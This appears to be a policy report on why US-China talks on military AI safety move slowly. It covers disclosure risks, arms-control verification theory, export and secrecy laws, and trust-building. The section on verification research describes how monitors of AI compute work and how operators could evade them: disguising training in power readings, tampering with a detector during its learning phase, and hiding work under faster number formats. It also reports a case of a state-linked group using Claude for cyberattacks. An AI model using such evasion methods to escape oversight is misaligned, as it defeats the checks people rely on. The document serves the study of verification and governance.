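An honest account of how a military AI system fails is also useful to anyone who wants to make it fail. Officials therefore have to work out how useful each fact would be to the other side before they mention it. This slows even private talks between two delegations, who can speak more freely than diplomats at a conference in Geneva.

### Five things a useful discussion would disclose

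A decision-support system is software that recommends actions to a commander. Officers would have to cover five subjects to teach a rival military something about making such a system safe.

| Subject | What they could say at little cost | Where it starts to help an attacker or reveal a capability |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | The military uses software of this kind | The name of a secret program, or the units that have it |
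| What it is for | It ranks threats or targets | Which decisions depend on it, and so what to disrupt |
| How engineers test it | They try bad data and broken links | The size of the trials, and the conditions nobody tested |
| How it has failed | The kind of error, such as using an old record | The input that causes the error, and how often it works |
| How people stop it | An officer can overrule it or switch it off | The signal, the delay, and what the system does next |

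The danger of discussing each subject in the table depends on the system, so it does not rise steadily from the first row to the last. Maven's existence is public, so confirming it reveals nothing new. With a cyber agent hidden in a rival's network, even the first subject is too dangerous to discuss, because the rival would start looking for the agent. A navy that describes a trial with 500 drones reveals that it can fly 500 drones together, even if it says nothing about how they performed.

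Attackers gain most from the last two subjects, particularly if the fault hasn't been fixed. But a safety engineer needs to know what kind of fault to look for, while an attacker needs to know what triggers it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* notes that any reporting standard would have to specify who receives what and how serious an incident must be before anyone reports it. It also notes that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they probably miss most military failures.

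### Why checking an agreement can expose a state

Secrecy is a bigger problem if the two sides want to limit their weapons. Rivals rarely do so, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating only partly explains this. A country could ease that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked, but the inspectors would also see things that would help their own government fight that country.

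Their model has one state that could secretly arm and another that tries to catch it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first state keeps an agreement if

[s + d(1 − s)]S ≥ sG − k

Here, s is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, and a cheat who is detected loses it. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. A successful program becomes known at once, so the cheat loses S in that case too.

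As an invented example, suppose S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.4. If a secret program has a 20% chance of success in each period, the other side must be able to detect at least 25% of attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the other side must be able to detect at least 50%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum level of access, called the security requirement. Above it, the inspecting government learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If that maximum corresponds to 40% detection in the example, the two sides can make a deal about the slower program but not about the faster one. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

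Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it hoped to resume them later. It still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which their spies could count without inspections.

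### How well does the model fit AI?

Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, and AI software is hard to limit for the same reasons. Engineers can copy a model to another building, change it after inspectors leave, or never show them the version that matters, so inspecting one computer more closely doesn't solve the problem.

The hardware is easier to find, but it serves many purposes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) contrasts a missile silo with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large group of AI chips falls between the two. It is a big industrial installation that uses a lot of power, but the same chips may train a commercial chatbot and analyze intelligence. An inspector checking how much computing a company used for training could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its chips and where its bottlenecks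 are.

Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Critics in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI can add to that fear, because a government must consider what a future system could infer from records it hands over today.

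*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that a ban on developing systems far more capable than people has a better chance, since no economy depends on them yet and it might be possible to tell their development apart from ordinary AI work. That may be too optimistic, because a company could use the same chips and many of the same methods for both.

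The model fits AI less well in other ways. It concerns limits on weapons, so it explains why a treaty would be slow much better than why a conversation would be. Two officers can discuss a kind of software fault without any inspection. The model also assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms, but the sensors researchers are now testing do produce them. And it treats each state as one actor that knows what it has, whereas the Pentagon may know very little about the inside of a company's AI model.

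Secrecy can prevent an agreement only if governments want one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about arms control generally. Daley makes a similar point about AI, arguing that a country that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rival about its progress.

### Rules on what people may say

Even a harmless disclosure can require permission. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets American officials classify information about weapons systems and about the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems important to national security. These categories cover nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table above. Officials can also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something new, so a delegation may need approval for its whole presentation, including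 sentences it has used before.

China's revised state secrets law, which took effect in May 2024, also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but which officials believe could do harm if leaked. A Chinese officer who is unsure what counts as a work secret is safer saying nothing.

Export rules can also restrict unclassified information, because telling a foreigner controlled technical information can count as an export under American law. These rules have been changing. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered some model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Quartz, 2026).

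In June 2026, new US controls treated remote access to certain advanced models as a controlled release. Companies had relied for years on three official opinions saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Under the June controls, showing a Chinese delegation how a model behaves might need a license, even if nobody handed over any code. Describing a published test in general terms probably would not need one, but a cautious company would still ask its lawyers.

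Companies also have secrets. A Pentagon official may know that a model recommended the wrong target but not why, because the answer is in training data and code that belong to the developer. The developer could send its engineers to the talks, but they would be explaining a valuable product to a country whose companies compete with theirs. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the September proposal for an incident channel came amid accusations of AI theft.

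### Failures that superiors never hear about

A delegation can't disclose a failure that its own ministry doesn't know about. A contractor who reports a bad test may lose the next order, and an officer may prefer to fix the problem quietly before promotions are decided. If neither reports it, the minister may assure a rival in good faith that nothing has gone wrong.

Obama's order forbids officials from classifying information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment. The rule is hard to enforce, because the people who might object usually can't read the file. Secrecy can also hide honest mistakes, as when the US Air Force's classified earthquake estimates went uncorrected during the test ban talks.

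The Soviet Union had a much worse case of secrecy. In 1975 an accident at a reactor near Leningrad revealed some of the dangers of its design. Soviet officials did not share the lessons with the operators at Chernobyl, who ran reactors of the same type and caused a far larger accident in 1986. If Western engineers had asked the Chernobyl operators about the design's weaknesses in 1985, the operators could not have told them.

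The Chinese Communist Party's campaign for stricter discipline may make officers more reluctant to report faults, though it could also punish those who hide them. American officers and companies face similar incentives, though usually with milder penalties. In both countries, the delay begins long before anyone contacts the other government.

### Why the weaker side may prefer opacity

Transparency is riskier when it would reveal a weakness. If a rival overestimates your forces, an accurate account of them makes you less safe. Britain worried about this between the wars, and Khrushchev later gave it as a reason for refusing nuclear inspectors.

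The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang made a related argument about nuclear weapons in a 2013 article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*. China's force was small, so its power to deter depended partly on an attacker being unsure whether a first strike would destroy every missile. The United States, with a much larger force, could reveal how many weapons it had without inviting an attack. Chinese diplomats have also long argued that being open about intentions matters more than publishing numbers.

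The same reasoning could apply to AI. A military that thinks its software is less reliable than a rival's might not want to compare failure rates, but it could comfortably discuss principles. China's civilian companies let anyone download some of their best models, but they gain users and influence by doing so, and the PLA would gain neither by publishing its faults. China's political system may also explain its military secrecy, because Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press and conceals its internal affairs. It is hard to separate the effect of the political system from that of military weakness.

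Secrecy can hurt even the weaker side. Saddam Hussein was so secretive that American intelligence agencies took the lack of evidence for weapons as a sign that he was hiding them well. A leader who hides an unreliable AI system may similarly convince a rival that the system is very good, and the rival may then hurry to deploy its own.

### What researchers can verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months.

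| Method | What it could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran, in the most detail | Rivals must trust the chip's maker; older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
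| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | The same | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Any violation that spies can discover | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Governments could use the three methods that rely on people fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes inspections as feasible now, though they need many people and can't run continuously. But inspectors see more than a sensor does, so relying on them brings back the problem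 that Coe and Vaynman identified.

Experiments with sensors have had promising results on a small scale. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip. A program learned what permitted work looked like, then flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the test used a small model, and the hidden training did not adapt to the detector. An operator who interfered while the program was learning could also stop it from detecting hidden training without setting off an alarm.

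Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the maximum amount of hidden work that a perfect meter could miss, as a share of what the machine could do in its declared mode. On an older Nvidia chip, the upper limit was 116%. It can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that would hide at least 41%. The limit fell to about 6% if the inspector could rerun the declared work and impose the strictest conditions. But rerunning the work means handing it to someone, so the most informative check also discloses more than most others.

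A power meter for a whole building reveals less about each computing job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they still detected at least 87% of disguised runs within a day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result. Nobody has yet reported the same detection performance in a real data center run by a hostile government.

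*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to check a data center's activity without exposing its secrets. A device would make a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the data center, and the inspector would receive only the fingerprints. The inspector could later ask the operator to submit selected originals to a secure facility, which would check them without showing them to the inspector. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Nobody has built the device yet. It also depends on guards making sure that no other connection leaves the building, and it is meant to catch the results of secret work on their way out, not to prevent the work.

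All of this works only if inspectors know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed agreements and found that they focus less on finding hidden sites than on monitoring known ones. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 advanced chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so as dangerous models come to need less computing power, detection will fail at these sites first.

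Research on verification can create secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that it could show people how to evade the restrictions. Daley suggests letting a trusted panel test the weaknesses and publish only its conclusions. He also recommends joint technical trials before governments settle their positions, as scientists did for two decades before the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, though AI would need much shorter cycles.

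Most of these methods check large-scale training, which is only part of the subject. A finished decision-support system can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, and a power meter can't show whether an officer had time to question a target. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that voluntary transparency about military AI currently seems an "insurmountable hurdle."

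### Discussing a failed test without naming the system

Suppose a navy tests software that ranks threats for a ship's commander. During the test, engineers correct a record to show that a supposed warship is a ferry. One part of the software keeps using the old record and recommending an attack. The commander notices and rejects the advice. This case is invented, but a delegation could describe a real one like it as follows.

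| Level | What the delegation can say | What it keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | An officer must be able to reject any recommendation, and corrections must reach every part of the software | Which systems already meet this standard |
| Procedures | Engineers change a record during each test and check whether the advice changes; a failure stops deployment until another team has repeated the test | The test data, the equipment and the number of trials |
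| Results | One tool kept using an old record; an officer caught the error, and engineers corrected the design | The tool, the ship, the sensor, the length of the delay and the failure rate |

The listeners can test what they hear the next day by correcting a record in their own software. The test is worth running even if the first delegation invented the whole story, which makes this kind of disclosure much easier than an arms limit.

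Describing the result carries some risk, because the listeners learn that the navy uses software to rank threats and might try to feed that software outdated records. The delegation should therefore wait until every ship has the corrected version, which could take months. Until then, it could share the principle and the test procedure without mentioning why the subject had become interesting.

Follow-up questions can gradually reveal the details this caution protects. Suppose the old record survived for between zero and 160 seconds. If the other side asks one well-chosen yes-or-no question about the delay at each of four meetings, it can narrow the range to 80, 40, 20 and then 10 seconds. The delegations can prevent this by agreeing in advance to answer only one question about timing, such as whether the correction took effect before the next recommendation.

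## How does mistrust slow talks on AI?

A government that doubts its rival's motives is slow to agree to a meeting or its subject. Even if a navy could describe a failed test without revealing a secret, the rival's officers might wonder why it was telling them. A government that expects its rival to break an agreement demands proof that the rival is complying, or signs something too vague to break. It may also hesitate to staff and fund the talks if it fears that the rival will use them as leverage, by demanding concessions in exchange for taking part or walking out during a dispute.

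### Why does the other side want to talk?

Some American analysts think Beijing discusses AI to delay restrictions while its companies catch up. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) attributes this view to the Council on Foreign Relations. The paper also cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who sees some use in talks but wants Washington to tighten export controls at the same time.

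Chinese commentators are suspicious too. In July, the columnist Chen Xia predicted the talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses", according to Asia Times (2026). Chen thought Trump wanted a success before the midterm elections, after which containment of China would become more obvious. Chen also suspected Washington of writing global AI rules that would keep other countries behind. Bessent had made that suspicion more plausible in May, when he said Washington wanted to build American values and ways of working into AI models and then spread them to other countries, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports.

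Chen's prediction partly came true. The United States tightened its chip controls on November 16, thirteen days after the elections. But the Commerce Department was also under pressure over reports that it had failed to stop chip smuggling, and Trump flew to China to meet Xi anyway. The timing doesn't prove that the talks were a pretext.

These doubts may have narrowed the agenda. Early in May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering three subjects: failures of frontier models, uncontrolled behavior by autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups. When Bessent announced the planned protocol a week later, he described only the danger from non-state groups. Fudan's analysts think this moved the conversation away from military rivalry and toward a threat that both governments could agree to discuss. Neither side has to explain its own conduct when the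 subject is non-state groups. The choice of finance officials could equally explain the narrowing, since they know more about bank security than about weapons.

### Will it keep its word?

The US and Chinese governments both say they want to stop AI-assisted cyberattacks, but each accuses the other of hacking. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, succeeding in a few cases. The Chinese government says it opposes hacking. A month before Anthropic's report, China's Ministry of State Security had accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the center that keeps China's standard time. That accusation did not concern AI.

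Neither government could check a promise not to use AI for such attacks, just as neither could check the 2015 cyber commitment. Limiting the talks to threats from criminals and terrorists avoids this problem but leaves out the hackers each government fears most.

A newer dispute concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Before the May summit, the White House alleged in a memorandum that there were "industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distill American models. Bessent said on July 21 that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory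 names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, because AI companies everywhere use it and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so a Chinese company that does so could break its contract. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

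This dispute directly affects safety work because testing a model for dangerous abilities and distilling it both involve sending it many questions and keeping the answers. If Chinese evaluators asked to test an unreleased American model, its developer could limit the number and type of questions, but would have to trust the evaluators not to train on the answers. American evaluators could more easily test Chinese models that anyone can download.

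### Chips and the price of talking

Linkage means making talks on one subject depend on concessions on another. China tried it in Geneva in 2024, when its delegation wanted the United States to lift export controls.

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has made exceptions. Around the Beijing summit in May 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not the best, to about ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips. Under rules from January, the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with them there. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to", while Fudan's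 analysts blamed the American conditions.

The rule of November 16 closed another route to restricted chips. Chinese companies had been training models on them in other countries' data centers, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil. Data centers anywhere in the world need a license to sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

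Washington presented the rule as enforcement of existing restrictions. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and said it violated the two countries' "common understandings", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026). He did not say which understandings he meant. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures.

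The US Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the latest restriction. Bessent, who prepared the AI dialogue, runs the Treasury, so He Lifeng can easily raise chips whenever Bessent raises safety.

### Why not trade chips for safety?

Singer describes a possible deal in which the United States would ease its chip controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. He thinks the United States should reject it, as it did in 2024. After the May summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a common American reason when he said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" the United States.

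If Washington traded chips for safety commitments, it couldn't get the chips back once a company had them, but a developer could drop a promised safety test without anyone outside noticing. Such a deal could even discourage safety measures, because Beijing might hold back some that it would otherwise have adopted for its own protection, in the hope of trading them later.

This argument would be stronger if the United States refused on principle to sell chips to China. It has offered them in return for a share of the revenue, so a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask why it won't accept safety commitments instead. An American might answer that revenue is easier to measure than safety. China's reluctance to take the H200s also suggests that offering second-best chips on American terms would win few concessions.

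China's case rests on the claim that a government can't separate AI safety from access to AI. Fudan's analysts call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. China can check whether a chip license has been granted, whereas Washington can make a friendly statement without giving anything up. Beijing sees Washington as asking China to help manage powerful AI while trying to stop Chinese companies from building it. On this view, safety rules that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead.

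That is a good argument against a joint limit on development but a poor one against an incident channel, because a warning about a runaway cyber agent would protect Chinese networks whatever chips Chinese companies can buy. Beijing's conduct in November suggests that it accepts this distinction, at least for some contacts. Xi met Trump three days after the new rule, and the two countries' naval and air delegations held talks in Shanghai that week. The AI session planned for November remains unconfirmed, but there is no evidence that the chip rule delayed it.

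Washington also uses pressure. Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions shortly before he meets Xi. He may think they strengthen his bargaining position, but Chinese officials who expect a new restriction before every meeting have less reason to prepare in good faith.

### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and treats American arms sales to the island as interference. A US law commits the government to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons. On July 17, 2024, only two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China's Foreign Ministry said it had suspended talks on arms control and nonproliferation because of those sales.

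Yet Xi agreed with Biden that November on human control of nuclear weapons, even though the dispute over Taiwan had stopped their officials from discussing nuclear arms. Two presidents can agree on a sentence in one meeting, but a working channel requires officials to keep meeting through the next arms sale. Tying talks to other disputes therefore does more damage to working channels than to brief agreements between leaders.

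Trump has made this kind of bargaining more tempting by calling arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", though other officials said that policy toward Taiwan had not changed. As of September 9, 2026, a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank. Its paper, *Xi Comes to Washington*, urged Trump to base arms sales on Taiwan's needs and American law rather than use them as leverage with Beijing.

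Delaying the package may have helped keep relations calm in 2026. If so, the calm depends on Trump continuing to postpone the decision, and postponing it forever would in effect give Beijing what it wants. Approving the sale would test whether the AI dialogue can survive a dispute over Taiwan, since nothing published in September protects the dialogue from suspension.

### What talks cost a leader at home

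Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump told reporters in Ireland on September 13, "Whoever wins AI wins." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown the day before. Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary but blamed the warnings on "negative forces". A leader who describes AI as a race that one country will win has trouble explaining why he is talking to a rival about slowing it down.

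Trump has nevertheless reached an agreement on AI at each of his three meetings with Xi in 2026. The table lists those agreements alongside his remarks, which come from Fudan's account of the May summit, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | What Trump said about limits | What he agreed with Xi |
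|---|---|---|
| May | They had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" | A dialogue between the two governments |
| September | He wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" | The dialogue, an incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications |
| November | He opposed "any form of robust regulation" | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account |

Trump's remarks grew more hostile to regulation as he made more agreements. The two are largely compatible, because none of the agreements limits what American companies may build. Trump can set up a phone line and still tell voters that he hasn't slowed AI development. His record suggests that talks on warnings and procedures can go ahead under him, but talks on slowing development would meet much more resistance.

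Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought significant global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. Within eleven days, both governments had announced the incident channel. Whether the channel counts as significant cooperation depends on whether it is staffed.

Critics in Congress make it politically harder for US officials to expand talks with China. By the time of the May summit, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied controls on the machines that make chips. An official who proposed technical meetings with Chinese engineers would probably have to answer questions about chips and espionage, even if the meetings were about AI safety.

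The administration is divided too. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which cites CNN, reports that Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier in November, and describes a wider split over overseas chip sales. Cautious officials can avoid trouble by waiting until departments settle their disagreements.

Officials who want to talk protect themselves by claiming that their country is ahead, as Bessent did in May. This reassures Americans who might otherwise see the talks as a sign of weakness. But Chinese audiences hear it too, and a Chinese official who accepts a meeting on those terms seems to admit that his country is behind. In July *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, responded in kind by writing about American "panic".

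### Does trust have to come first?

The history of nuclear talks suggests that governments can cooperate without first trusting each other. Russian officers joined the Year 2000 center a few months after the Kosovo war, and American and Soviet admirals agreed on rules at sea while their ships were following each other. Trust matters more when engineers have to share complicated technology. Discussing farm trade, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, suggested that the American and Chinese governments begin with "something relatively easy" and let the results build trust, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

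A short calculation shows why easy steps need so little trust. Let t be the chance that the rival responds in good faith, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it takes advantage. A step is worth taking if

t > L/(G + L)

Suppose a government that sends its rival an honest malfunction notice gains 4 if the rival acts in good faith and loses 1 if it doesn't. Sending the notice is worthwhile if the chance of good faith is more than 20%. If delivering a large shipment of chips would gain 40 or lose 60, the chance would have to be more than 60%. The figures are invented, but they show why a government that puts the chance of its rival's good faith at 30% can sensibly send the notice and withhold the chips.

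The American psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a strategy in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He wanted a government to announce in advance a series of small conciliatory steps that its rival could see for itself, and invite the rival to match them. The government would carry out each step on schedule even if the rival had ignored the one before, and take larger steps if the rival responded. Throughout, it would keep enough military strength to punish an attack, so that it would not be ruined if its hopes proved wrong. Osgood called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

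Events in 1963 looked like a test of GRIT. On June 10 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev soon said that the Soviet Union would stop making strategic bombers. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that these and later moves broadly supported the theory. But the Cuban missile crisis had ended only eight months earlier, so the case isn't evidence that GRIT works without a crisis. The steps also required little sacrifice, since missiles were already replacing bombers.

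A rival can accept a concession without offering one in return. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. A government that expects tricks will see a friendly gesture as another trick. Repeated gestures may also convince it that waiting will bring better offers.

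The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) why easy gestures persuade so few people. A step is informative only if a government with bad intentions would be unlikely to take it. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is acting in good faith. If an honest government would match an easy step 90% of the time and a dishonest one 60% of the time, Washington's estimate rises only to 39% when Beijing matches it. If the step requires such a large sacrifice that a dishonest government would match it just 10% of the time, while an honest one still would 90% of the time, the estimate rises to 79%.

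A distrustful government learns the least about its rival from the low-stakes steps it can risk taking. Repetition helps somewhat. In the example, four matched low-stakes steps would raise the estimate to 68%, but only if a dishonest rival decided separately each time whether to match. A patient cheat would match all four and wait for something worth stealing. Small steps are therefore better for making particular accidents less dangerous than for showing whether a rival can be trusted, and an incident channel only has to do the first.

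For AI, the choice of step matters a great deal.

| Possible step | What the rival could check | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Name an office that answers incident messages | Whether someone replies to a test message | Close the office |
| Give notice of a large drone exercise | Whether the exercise matches the notice | Stop giving notice |
| Keep armed drones away from the rival's ships for 60 days | Where the drones fly | Let the 60 days run out |
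| Promise that officers review every target software proposes | Almost nothing | Change the order in secret |
| Deliver advanced chips | Whether they arrive | Nobody can get them back |

The three steps at the top would suit Osgood's method. A deal that traded chips for safety would combine the weaknesses of the two steps at the bottom, because one side would give up something it could never recover in exchange for a promise it could not check.

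Even the easy steps are politically difficult. Osgood asked leaders to continue for a while even if the other side did not respond, but if an American president did so, critics in Congress would have a new example of weakness to cite every month. A fixed end date would help, because the president could then let the step lapse without announcing a retreat.

### Two leaders or lasting institutions?

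Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Xi had met him at the airport, which Ng says Xi had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. If the thaw depends on this friendship, an election, an illness or a quarrel could end it.

Some of the dialogue between the United States and China has begun to work without Trump and Xi present. The Board of Trade, which the two governments set up after the May summit, held its first formal meeting by video on November 13, and officials planned a separate working group on agriculture. The two countries' military maritime consultations began long before Trump and Xi became friends, and they continued through the chip dispute. After the September summit, analysts told CBS News that new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

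The arrangements for AI are weaker than those for trade and naval safety, which have stronger institutions behind them. Officials discussed AI during trade talks in July and September, but there is no public sign that they have finished either the incident channel or the military memorandum. Trump also reopened a dialogue that had lapsed when Biden left office, which shows how much it depends on who is president. The 2026 improvement in relations on AI therefore seems to depend mostly on the leaders themselves.

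A lasting institution keeps working even when leaders are busy or angry. The two presidents expect to meet in Miami in mid-December, and the current trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. An AI session held after that date, with no summit to prepare for, would be better evidence of such an institution than another announcement in Miami.

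## What could be prepared now so that talks start quickly?

Officials who get permission to meet a rival can spend months deciding what to discuss, whom to send and how to define key terms. Experts outside government can do much of this work beforehand, because they don't need a summit to justify a meeting.

### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February. They discussed what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks, and how non-state groups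 might misuse AI, according to *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026).

The American participants include Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, and R. David Edelman, a former White House official with seven years in the dialogue, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The Chinese participants who have published proposals, such as Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, work at universities. Their center does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance, but does not list the defense ministry as a client.

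The two teams have written parallel glossaries of AI terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared almost five years after the dialogue began. The experts added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Readers can see where the two countries' definitions differ, and neither side has to accept the other's wording.

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each published proposals for the United States and China in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarizes them. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack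 nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and health care. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy.

Sisson's rule would still let a president order such an attack. In a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl had earlier suggested a stricter pledge that the two governments never use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. As of September 17, neither government had publicly endorsed the September proposals.

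### Do unofficial meetings change policy?

The best-known precedent is Pugwash, a series of conferences named after the village in Nova Scotia where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957. Some participants soon had influence in government. For example, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, weeks before they joined Kennedy's White House.

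In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at an unofficial Pugwash conference in London proposed using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground nuclear tests, which would reduce the need for inspectors. Three months later, Khrushchev accepted the idea in a letter to Kennedy, in which he also offered two or three inspections a year. The proposal was not enough to secure a complete test ban.

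Another idea took much longer. At a 1964 Pugwash conference in India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defenses against missiles would speed up the arms race. Soviet leaders still rejected this argument in 1967, but signed a treaty limiting such defenses in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), partly credits contacts between scientists. The Soviets also had reason to fear an expensive competition with American technology, so it is hard to say how much the scientists mattered.

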